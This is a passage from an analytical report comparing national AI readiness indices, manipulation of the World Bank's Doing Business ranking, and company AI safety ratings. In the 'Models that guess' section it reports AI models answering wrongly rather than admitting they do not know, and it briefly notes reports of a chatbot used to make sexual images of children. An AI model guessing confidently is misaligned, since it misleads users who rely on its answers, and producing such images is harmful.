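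This choice is defensible, but it makes the intervals narrower than the full audit would. They show how far a rank depends on scales and weights for a reader who already accepts full compensation, meaning that a high score in one area can fully offset a low score in another. That assumption mattered most, and the publishers seem uneasy about it in one respect, since they added a penalty to limit compensation. Even among the linear versions, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

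### Which reversals survive

| Country | Oxford rank | GIRAI rank | GIRAI rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 10 | 1 | 1–1 |
| United States | 1 | 27 | 21–33 |
| Singapore | 7 | 40 | 38–51 |
| China | 8 | 42 | 40–72 |

China's published rank is near the favourable end of a very wide interval. Saudi Arabia, ranked 67th with an interval of 67 to 81, and the United Arab Emirates, ranked 55th with an interval of 55 to 69, both have the best rank in their intervals. South Africa ranks 77th, near the unfavourable end of its interval of 48 to 79. The low weight on civil society may explain these positions, because equal weights would lower the ranks of countries where campaigners have little freedom and raise those of countries where campaigners are active.

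Norway stays first on GIRAI within these limits, so its reversals with the other three countries depend on how stable Oxford's order is. The United States leads Norway on Oxford's index by more than nine points with either equal or estimated weights, so that reversal is one of the firmest in the comparison. With equal weights, Singapore's lead over Norway shrinks to 0.15 points and China's lead disappears, so the reversal between China and Norway depends on Oxford's weights.

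The United States, Singapore and China rank in the same order on both indices. The US interval ends above the other two, but Singapore's and China's overlap, so GIRAI offers little basis for ranking one above the other.

France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all have intervals entirely above the American one, and the Netherlands' interval reaches no lower than 13th. Oxford ranks all four below the United States, so these reversals hold up too. Latvia's case is less certain because, although it ranks 18 places above the United States on GIRAI, its interval runs from 8th to 23rd and overlaps the American one. The intervals of Australia, Japan and Canada also overlap it. An overlap does not prove that the order ever changes, because one country's worst rank and another's best may come from different versions of the index. Checking whether it does would require comparing the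 two countries within each version.

Saudi Arabia and Latvia, the most extreme pair in the earlier comparison, remain far apart. On GIRAI, the worst rank in Latvia's interval is 44 places above the best rank in Saudi Arabia's.

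## Missing evidence, revisions and gaming

A country's rank can change while its conduct stays the same, because researchers find more evidence or the publisher corrects an error or revises the method. Governments also learn which actions earn points, so a higher rank may mainly reflect that they understand the index better.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot find

Iida and colleagues think a lack of public information makes their index understate China's readiness. They also point out that the country's technology industry works largely apart from Western platforms, which makes it harder to measure from outside.

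Under the weights estimated earlier for Oxford's index, about four more points for public sector adoption, China's weakest pillar, would lift the country from 8th to 5th. A score as high as South Korea's 79.23 would put it 3rd, almost level with France. China could therefore gain five places by publishing more about the systems its government already runs. But secrecy can hide failed projects as well as successful ones, so the missing evidence would not necessarily help China.

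GIRAI's researchers can score only what they find in public. If they find no policy document on a subject, the country gets zero points for documents. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that countries differ in what they publish and that this may affect the results. If researchers overlooked a binding law on human oversight that would have earned 15 of the 22 available points, the country's final score would be about 2 points lower. That is more than the gap between the United States in 27th place and Kyrgyzstan in 31st.

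Cut-off dates have a similar effect. GIRAI's evidence ends on 30 September 2025, before Kazakhstan's president signed the country's first comprehensive AI law that November. The 2026 edition could therefore count the law only as a draft, which earns 1 point for its type instead of the 12 given to a binding law.

### Filling the gaps

When a statistical source lacks a figure, most publishers estimate it, a practice called imputation. According to UCLA, the 2024 edition of Oxford's index filled gaps with averages for a country's region and income group, and left out countries that lacked data for more than half of the indicators. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) uses past trends and correlations between indicators.

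GIRAI's publishers first look for an older figure from the same source. If there is none, they usually take the average of countries in the same region and income group, and widen the region if they find no match.

Corland's rule of law score is 30. Suppose its figure for low-carbon electricity is missing. GIRAI averages these two indicators, and the average makes up 6% of the score before any deduction for misuse.

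| Treatment of the missing figure | Value used | Average of the two indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | None | 30 |
| Use the average of similar countries | 70 | 50 |
| Count it as zero | 0 | 15 |

The choice of how to treat Corland's missing electricity figure changes its total by up to 2.1 points. Even leaving the figure out amounts to assuming that Corland does as badly on electricity as on the rule of law.

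GIRAI takes 15 indicators from outside sources. Only 73 of the 2,025 values are missing, but they are concentrated in a few places. Palestine lacks eight of the 15 indicators, Kosovo seven, and Antigua and Barbuda and Hong Kong five each. Labour rights and access to public information account for 38 of the gaps, so estimates for missing values matter most on subjects where neighbouring countries can differ sharply.

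When GIRAI's auditors compared the ranking with one that used no imputed values, Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved by at least ten places, and Hong Kong, Oman and Ukraine by at least four. Adeleke and colleagues concede that the ranks of Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda may reflect the imputation method rather than actual policy. The published rank intervals don't include this uncertainty, because every version of the ranking used to calculate them relies on the same imputed data. Palestine's interval of 97 to 108 is therefore probably too narrow.

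Filling gaps with peer averages also rewards governments for withholding figures that are worse than their neighbours' average, and penalises them for withholding better ones. Counting gaps as zero removes the reward for secrecy but penalises small or occupied territories that international surveys don't reach.

Some publishers leave a country out entirely when its data are missing. The OECD scores governments' use of AI from a survey they complete themselves. Its *Adopting and governing AI in government* has no 2025 scores for Germany or the United States because neither took part. Publishers of company safety ratings must also decide whether to leave out a developer that doesn't answer a questionnaire.

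### Oxford's correction

Iida and colleagues announced in a footnote that the December 2025 version of their index contained incorrect scores and ranks, but they did not explain the error. Cruz and UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Improves Its Ranking in Global Government AI Readiness Index* reported many of the December ranks, so a comparison is possible.

| Country | December 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
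|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 57 | 45 | +12 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 | +6 |
| South Korea | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Singapore | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| China | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Türkiye | 48 | 53 | −5 |
| Taiwan | 26 | 31 | −5 |
| India | 21 | 27 | −6 |

News reports and official announcements together give December ranks for at least 22 countries. The correction moved 18 of them, by almost four places on average. It also reversed the order of some pairs of countries. Indonesia, for example, was seven places ahead of the Philippines in December and three places behind in January.

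China fell two places even though its score apparently rose. Cruz gives its December total as 75.55, and the estimated weights put its corrected total at 76.27. South Korea, which had been behind China, rose to about 76.89. (The estimated weights also reproduce the December total of 54.69 that UzDaily reports for Uzbekistan, which is further evidence that they are right.)

The Philippines' governance score rose by exactly 12.50 points, from 70.84 to 83.34. Such a round number suggests the publisher changed the answer to one or two yes-or-no questions. This rise accounts for about two-thirds of the country's gain in total score. Before the correction, a Filipino official reading the results would have seen a governance weakness that was partly a data error.

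### A new framework

China ranked 16th in Oxford's 2023 edition, 23rd in 2024 and 8th in 2025. Iida and colleagues attribute the latest rise to growing evidence of what China can do, citing its research output, AI models and progress in making chips. But the 2025 edition also introduced the new research question and pillars described earlier.

Singapore, by contrast, fell from 2nd to 7th from one edition to the next. In early 2025, before that drop, Richard Stirling, the head of Oxford Insights, considered it the most AI-ready government because of its balanced performance, according to The Astana Times' *What It Takes to Be AI Ready Government?*. Singapore's government is unlikely to have become much less ready in a year, so the new framework probably explains much of the fall.

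A publisher can separate the effect of a new method from real change by applying the new method to the old data:

New₂ − Old₁ = (New₂ − New₁) + (New₁ − Old₁)

A change of method can lower an actor's score even when the actor has improved. Suppose an index that measured only capability adds safeguards and weights the two equally. Corland scored 80 in the first year under the old method. In the second year it improves to 82 for capability and 44 for safeguards, which average to 63. Journalists would report a fall of 17 points. But Corland would have scored 60 in the first year under the new method, so it improved by 3 points and the change of method lowered its score by 20.

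Without such a recalculation, nobody can say how much of China's 15-place rise is progress. Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023) had already warned that a change in score can't always be traced to a particular policy or event. Iida and colleagues plan to refine their approach again in 2026, so the next comparison may have the same problem.

GIRAI's publishers are more careful when comparing their two editions. They compare only matching evidence, such as whether a country has a policy on children's rights and whether that policy is binding, rather than overall scores. They also reclassified some of the older evidence to fit the new definitions.

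Governments have shown less caution. The table shows how several of them, or news reports about them, presented the 2025 results.

| Country | Announced rise | Explanation or description |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 14 places, to 51st | The minister credited efforts to put AI at the service of society |
| Kazakhstan | 16 places, to 60th | Stronger policies, infrastructure and public-sector use |
| Cambodia | 27 places, to 118th | "Remarkable progress" |
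| Ukraine | 14 places, to 40th | Progress towards global technology leadership |

These come from Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*, Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking*, AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) and Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation's *+14 spots in a year* (2025). The explanations may be partly right. Kazakhstan, for example, created a ministry for AI in 2025. But Egypt climbed 14 places with a gain of only 1.9 points, and Middle East AI News reports that only four of the top ten countries in the Middle East and Africa scored higher than in 2024. The other six probably did become readier for AI during a year of heavy investment. The new framework was probably harder to score well on, and Egypt lost less from it than its rivals did.

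### The fall of Doing Business

The best-documented case of pressure on a ranking involves the World Bank's Doing Business report, which first appeared in 2003. It scored countries on how easily a firm could complete tasks such as getting a permit, registering property and paying taxes. Its last edition ranked 190 economies.

Changes to its methods caused trouble before anyone proved interference. Chile's rank fell sharply under the left-wing president Michelle Bachelet, and in 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, said the fall reflected changes in method, not worse business conditions. Researchers at the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion after recalculating the ranks with a constant method. An outside audit found no evidence of political manipulation. Still, Chilean politicians had spent years arguing over a decline that resulted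 largely from the changes in method.

In August 2020 the Bank suspended the report because of irregularities in its data. That December it published corrections for four countries.

| Edition | Country | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | 78 | 85 |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | 34 | 28 |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | 62 | 63 |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 16 | 16 |

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in September 2021. Its investigators found that a draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. The Bank was seeking more capital from its members at the time, and China's support mattered. According to the investigators, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressed staff to find ways to raise China's score. Staff changed the data on starting a business,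 legal rights for borrowers and paying taxes, and China ended up 78th again.

Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings. The Fund's board reviewed the case and decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role.

The investigators found that staff had altered Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition, putting the country ahead of Jordan at the top of the list of most improved economies. The change moved Saudi Arabia only one place in the main ranking, so a check for large rank movements would have missed it. The Bank was also selling advice on improving the business climate to governments, including Saudi Arabia's. An outside panel that reviewed the method in 2021 objected to the Bank scoring countries while accepting money to coach them on their scores.

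The Bank ended Doing Business on the day it released the investigation. Its successor, Business Ready, began in 2024 with 50 economies. It scores ten topics under three pillars but gives no overall rank. It also adds surveys of firms to the opinions of lawyers and other experts, and the Bank publishes the detailed data so outsiders can repeat the calculations. Governments can still lobby over a topic score, but no single number is as prestigious as the old rank was.

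### Do rankings change behaviour?

Governments have reason to lobby over rankings because rankings matter. Some of the best evidence of their influence comes from *Politics by Number* (2015), a study by the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons of the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking. The report sorts countries into tiers. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once they appeared in it, and harsh ratings added to the effect. Shame may not be the only cause, because the United States can withhold some aid from countries in the lowest tier.

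Doing Business offers a cleaner test because the World Bank could not directly punish a country for a poor rank. *The Power of Ranking* (2019), by Kelley, Simmons and Rush Doshi, found that governments changed their regulations in response to public ranking, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to raise their rank. The paper's experiment with American portfolio managers also found signs that a country's rank influences how investors see it.

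India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report to 63rd in the 2020 edition, after its ministries worked together for years to improve its rank. Much of this work was real reform, including a new bankruptcy law. But the report assessed India only through Mumbai and Delhi, so faster permits could raise the country's rank only if those two cities issued them.

A law can also change with little effect in practice. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2015) compared the regulatory compliance times in Doing Business with those that firms reported in surveys and found almost no correlation. Many firms got their permits far faster than the rules implied, often through connections or informal deals. A reform that shortened the official procedure could improve a country's rank without changing how long most firms waited.

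Evidence from outside the index is the best way to tell a real reform from one meant to improve the indicator. A trafficking law should lead to prosecutions and fewer victims, but passing the law doesn't guarantee either.

### AI ranks as official targets

The President of Uzbekistan's *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets a target of reaching the top 50 of Oxford's index by 2030, and makes the minister of digital technologies personally accountable for carrying out the resolution. Oxford's index rewards governments for having a national AI policy, so adopting the strategy may itself have helped Uzbekistan towards the target.

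In August 2026 the President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* credited the country's own work for a 25-place rise to 62nd. The framework changed during that rise, but the change can't explain the whole rise, because Uzbekistan gained 17 of the 25 places between the 2023 and 2024 editions, which used almost the same method.

The estimated weights suggest how it could reach the top 50. Uzbekistan's corrected score would be about 56.1, and Chile's, in 50th place, about 59.3. Two very different routes would close that gap if other countries stood still:

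| Route | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Policy and governance | Policy Capacity from 80.5 to 100, and Governance from 79.1 to 87.4 |
| Computing, networks and data | AI Infrastructure from 47.1 to 59.8 |

The government could probably make much of the progress on policy and governance with documents, budgets and committees, while infrastructure takes years and a great deal of money. A minister who answers for the rank therefore has a reason to start with policy and governance.

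Uzbekistan seems to be doing more than that. The presidency reports that it has put $24 million of computing equipment into operation, and that users took up 90% of a new supercomputer's capacity within a month. The resolution also sets targets that don't depend on any index, such as $1.5 billion a year in AI software and services, and the use of AI in 10% of services on the government's online portal. If those numbers rise along with the rank, the improvement is probably real.

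Other governments have set looser goals. Ukraine's ministry wants the country to be in the world's top three for AI adoption in the public sector. Ukraine scores 80.24 on Oxford's pillar for public sector adoption, while France, in third place, scores 97.18.

### Ties between rankers and governments

Governments can also influence a ranking by supplying its evidence. Iida and colleagues invite countries to submit material on their AI work for the 2026 edition. This could fix mistakes and fill gaps, especially for countries that publish little in English. It could also favour governments with staff to spare, which have no reason to submit their failures. GIRAI relies on its own network of researchers, and Adeleke and colleagues state that governments had no say in which countries the index covers.

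Oxford Insights also has a commercial interest in governments. Its profile on the website of ADS, a British trade association (*Oxford Insights*), lists digital delivery, user research and evaluation services, and describes its work with governments on AI and digital strategy. The firm is open about this, and its chief executive writes in the 2025 report that it has been a privilege to support many governments.

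Oxford Insights both scores governments and sells them services, an arrangement similar to the one the outside panel criticised at the World Bank. But no public evidence shows that Oxford Insights changed a score for a client or that it sells advice on improving a rank. Stirling attended a technology conference in Kazakhstan in early 2025 and praised the country's AI programmes, but The Astana Times mentions no contract.

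The index's advisory council includes an adviser to Bangladesh's AI programme and a director of AI Singapore, a national programme. Singapore fell five places in that edition, so their presence doesn't seem to have helped its ranking.

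## How company safety ratings compare with capability rankings

Company safety ratings have most of the same problems as national indices, but they cover far fewer actors and depend more on individual judgement. In 2026, the same two companies topped the best-known safety rating and the main capability rankings. The safety and capability rankings had differed sharply a year earlier. The lower half of the safety ranking is also much less certain than the upper half.

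### Inside the AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety benchmarks, press reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. They gave this evidence to seven outside reviewers, of whom six are academics and one heads a campaign group.

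Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so each reviewer decided which ones mattered most. It then turned the letters into points, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and calculated each company's score S:

S = (1/6) Σ g_d

Here g_d is the average of the reviewers' grades in domain d. The six domains count equally.

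| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
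| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

(xAI now calls itself SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.)

The domains have equal weight but different numbers of indicators, so individual indicators can carry different weights. Existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling very advanced AI, has four indicators, and information sharing has ten. A reviewer who weighted indicators equally within each domain would give each existential safety indicator 4.2% of the total and each information sharing indicator 1.7%.

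Existential safety still contributes the least to differences in the companies' total scores, because six of the nine companies fail it. If each letter grade is converted to the lowest score that earns it, the domain accounts for about 11% of the variance in the totals, although it has 17% of the weight. Governance accounts for about 20%.

The letter grades also hide detail because the institute appears to round scores down. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it gets a C+. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). A fall of 0.03 points lowered its grade from a C+ to a C, though the 2026 report still lists the grade as a C+ in one place. An F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, about twice the range of any other grade, so the letters are least informative about the weakest companies.

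### Agreement at the top

The institute chose which companies to grade partly by capability, using the 11 April 2026 leaderboard on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. It also considered companies' investment in advanced AI and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition. DeepSeek came eighth for safety, so its positions in the two rankings are roughly similar.

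The safety index and the capability ranking also agree about the leaders, with both placing Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and OpenAI ahead of Meta. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, combines the results of many tests into an Intelligence Index. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026) ranks Anthropic's best model first, with 65 points. OpenAI came second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44.

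This agreement is recent. In July 2025, Artificial Analysis gave xAI's new Grok 4 model the highest score it had recorded. The Future of Life Institute published an edition of its safety index that month.

| Company | Best model's capability score, July 2025 | Place on the AI Safety Index, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 73 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 70 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 70 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 7 |
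| Anthropic | 64 | 1 |

The safety index does not simply follow capability. Of the ten possible pairs among the five companies, nine have different capability scores, and the safety index ranked six of those nine in the opposite order. Anthropic was first for safety and last for capability. Its safety score has barely changed since, from 2.67 in December 2025 to 2.66 in July 2026, while its models have risen from the bottom of this group to the top of the capability ranking.

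Company safety ratings may still partly agree with capability rankings. The leading companies can afford large safety teams, their models most need testing for dangerous abilities, and they publish more for reviewers to read. Some safety benchmarks may also reward capability itself, which would strengthen the correlation.

The sample limits conclusions about that link. The institute picked companies largely because they had very capable models, so the sample covers a narrow range of capability, just as a list of the most AI-ready countries covers a narrow range of readiness. Including dozens of smaller developers could give a very different correlation.

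Capability rankings sometimes disagree with each other too. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tie on the benchmark index of Epoch AI, a research group. But when Epoch's staff graded both models on tasks from their own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Anthropic's model scored 17 points higher. The order of the top two companies can therefore depend on which ability an evaluator tests.

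### Models that guess

A single evaluator can also produce opposite rankings of the same models. Besides its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. For each model, it reports how often the model guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

A low rate means the model usually recognises the limits of its knowledge. The results for OpenAI's model come from the November article on its second-place ranking, and the others come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

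| Model | Company | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

OpenAI's model ranked second in the world for capability in November, ahead of both Google models, but it guessed far more often than either. A model that answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the rest would give 236 wrong answers, while one that answered only 500 correctly but guessed on 4% of the rest would give 20. A nurse with no time to check answers should prefer the second model, although a student who checks every answer might prefer the first.

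Guessing is a narrow part of safety, and a model that rarely guesses might still help someone build a weapon. The companies' models also ran at different effort settings, which can affect the results. Still, Google does far better on this measure than OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies above it on the AI Safety Index. The index includes benchmarks of honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), but they are a small part of one domain, and it covered older models.

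### Which places are secure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade in every domain than any of the six companies ranked below them. No change in the domain weights could therefore put one of those six, such as Meta or Z.ai, above any of the top three.

Domain weights matter more lower in the ranking. Z.ai scores higher than Meta on current harms, so a large enough weight on that domain would move it above Meta overall. Changing how the domain grades are combined would have a larger effect. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+ and Google DeepMind would get a D. The other six would tie at F, although Meta's published score is four times Mistral's.

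That rule suits anyone who thinks a good whistleblowing policy cannot make up for a company's lack of a credible plan for controlling advanced AI. It would also remove most of the information that a customer or regulator could use to compare the other six. The institute's plain average keeps that information, but lets a high score in one domain fully offset a low score in another.

Z.ai's 0.23-point overall lead over xAI is a harder case. It comes mostly from the current harms domain, where Z.ai has a C- and xAI has an F. The reviewers' grades for xAI reflect reports that people used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children and to "nudify" photographs of real people. We can check how much the order depends on this domain by multiplying each company's overall score by six to get its total, then subtracting its possible score for current harms.

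| | Z.ai | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Total across six domains | 5.28 | 3.90 |
| Current harms, range for the published letter | 1.7 to 2.0 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Average of the other five domains | 0.66 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.78 |

The last two ranges overlap, so the published grades don't show which company would lead if current harms were excluded. Converting the letters directly to points puts xAI ahead by 0.54 to 0.34, but this method is unreliable for companies this close because it wrongly ranks Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai on the full index.

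The domain is still worth keeping, because harm that has already happened is among the best evidence available about a company's safety. But Z.ai ranks higher because it has caused fewer visible harms, which may not reflect better preparation for future risks. Z.ai gets an F for risk assessment and has no published safety framework, while xAI has one.

Checking these close results properly would require the reviewers' individual grades, which the institute keeps confidential. Outsiders cannot tell from an average whether the reviewers agreed, because a B+ and a D- average 2.0, the same as two Cs. They also cannot remove one reviewer at a time and recalculate the ranking, as statisticians routinely do with the indicators in a country index.

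Not every reviewer graded every domain. If four people graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade from F to D-, the company's overall score would rise by 0.7/(4 × 6), or about 0.03, which is three times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Two such changes would raise xAI's overall grade from an F to a D-.

Confidentiality probably makes it easier for reviewers to be frank about companies that may fund their field or hire their students. But the reviewers' names are already public, and confidentiality prevents readers from calculating a rank interval like GIRAI's.

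Changes in rank between editions can also reflect small differences in score. The institute reports that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and that Meta rose from sixth to fourth, but in the December 2025 edition the companies in fourth to eighth place all scored between 0.98 and 1.17 points.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
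| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |

The safety ratings of xAI and DeepSeek fell by enough to matter, but part of the drop may be due to changes in the assessment. The institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer joined the panel.

### What a company says and what it does

The five companies that answered the institute's survey ranked in the top five, and the four that did not, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, ranked in the bottom four. If answering the survey were unrelated to rank, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126.

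Companies that care about safety may be more willing to answer the survey, in which case responding is a sign of that concern. Answering may also raise a grade directly, because "survey engagement" is one of the ten information sharing indicators and the answers provide evidence on subjects such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the monitoring of AI systems inside the company. xAI had responded before but did not this time, and its information sharing grade fell from C to D.

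Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by the institute. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports doing so and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive was the only leader of a graded company to sign it.

If a reviewer weighted the ten information sharing indicators equally and gave an A (4.0) for meeting one of these two and nothing for missing it, each would be worth 4.0/(10 × 6), or about 0.07 points overall. Together they would be worth about 0.13 points, far more than Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud but less than its lead over xAI. Nobody outside the panel knows how much weight the reviewers gave them.

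Both indicators are defensible. A survey is one of the few ways to learn about practices that companies do not publish, and a public commitment to restraint at least gives others something to hold a company to. But a company could refuse to sign such a commitment because it disagrees with a ban, and still run careful tests. The second indicator therefore measures agreement with the publisher's policy, and safety practice only indirectly.

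More broadly, reviewers mostly see what companies choose to show. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. It cannot verify companies' claims, and it left out some important subjects, such as spending on security against model theft, because companies rarely disclose them. It also warns that it may undervalue a good safety culture because it focuses on documents.

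Disclosing little can raise or lower a company's safety rating, depending on the reviewer. Some reviewers found little to evaluate about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Openness can also lower a rating. Reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies, a criticism that is easiest to make of a company that has a policy and attracts press attention.

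Reviewers' treatment of military work shows how uneven grading can be. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have all pursued defence partnerships, and xAI has promised to deploy AI for the military "without ideological constraints". But according to the institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military use only when they graded Anthropic. Fixed weights and a separate grade for each indicator would have required them to consider it for every company.

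The institute also tried to correct a bias against Chinese companies, which mostly respond to laws, standards and draft rules, while American companies often make voluntary promises. The grading sheets describe the relevant Chinese regulations so that reviewers do not treat a missing promise as a missing safeguard. This makes the comparison fairer, but the institute notes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment, so they are partly a measure of the government rather than the companies.

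Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, because one indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning (further training) a model, and this is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the model. But Alibaba, which also releases open-weight models, got a C- for current harms, the domain that contains this indicator, while Mistral got an F. Releasing open-weight models also does not stop a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy.

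Axios also points out that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. This probably lowers everyone's grades more than it changes the companies' order. Those concerns do affect the choice of domains, because a company that thinks existential risk is exaggerated will do badly on existential safety. Mistral would still be last without that domain, because it has at most 1.98 points in total on the other five, while DeepSeek has at least 2.1.

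The Future of Life Institute calls the index impartial, but it also wants the grades to change how companies behave. It says it aims to make safety practices visible and comparable, so that pressure on companies' reputations offsets the commercial pressure to cut corners. A simple letter grade works better for that purpose than a table of intervals. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and pointed out that more than half of them now answer it. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from the index's publisher, and xAI has stopped answering the survey.

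### Three other ratings

Other organisations rate many of the same companies, but each assesses something narrower. SaferAI rates only companies' published safety frameworks, the policies describing how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework receives between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with a lower score for "we may consider" than for "we will".

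*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power, risks and use. It used 100 indicators, each worth one point. A company can earn a point for disclosing something even if the information isn't reassuring.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, framework score | Transparency index, December 2025 |
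|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google DeepMind (Google) | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No framework | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud (Alibaba) | 0.87 | No framework | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No framework | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No framework | 18 |

Anthropic comes first among these companies on all three. SaferAI and the AI Safety Index have five companies in common and order only one of the ten pairs differently, Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's used more discretionary phrasing, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks, so the difference in scope could explain the reversal.

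But differences in scope don't fully explain the disagreement. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain, but its own reviewers do the scoring. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, whereas SaferAI had put Meta ahead, though by only one percentage point. Both companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments, so some of the difference may reflect real change.

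Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI on SaferAI's rating is just as thin. SaferAI gives a quarter of the weight to each of four dimensions. Anthropic scores 49% on risk governance to OpenAI's 35%, but averages only 29.3% on the other three, where OpenAI averages 32.7%. If g is the weight on governance and the others share the rest equally, the two companies tie when:

49g + 29.3(1 − g) = 35g + 32.7(1 − g)

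This gives g of about 0.19, so OpenAI would draw level if the weight on governance fell from 25% to about 19%, and would move ahead at any lower weight.

SaferAI's scores are low partly by design, because the criteria describe what mature high-risk industries do. Even a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only 51%. The scores also depend entirely on the text of a company's framework, so a company can get credit for commitments it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits), although its framework commits it to sharing evaluation results. A company with good practices but a vague framework would score lower than its practices merit.

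The ratings also treat missing frameworks differently. SaferAI does not score a company without one, so Mistral avoids a low score there, although it promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The AI Safety Index gives Mistral an F. SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is the same kind of tie that critics of the World Bank's Doing Business report found troubling.

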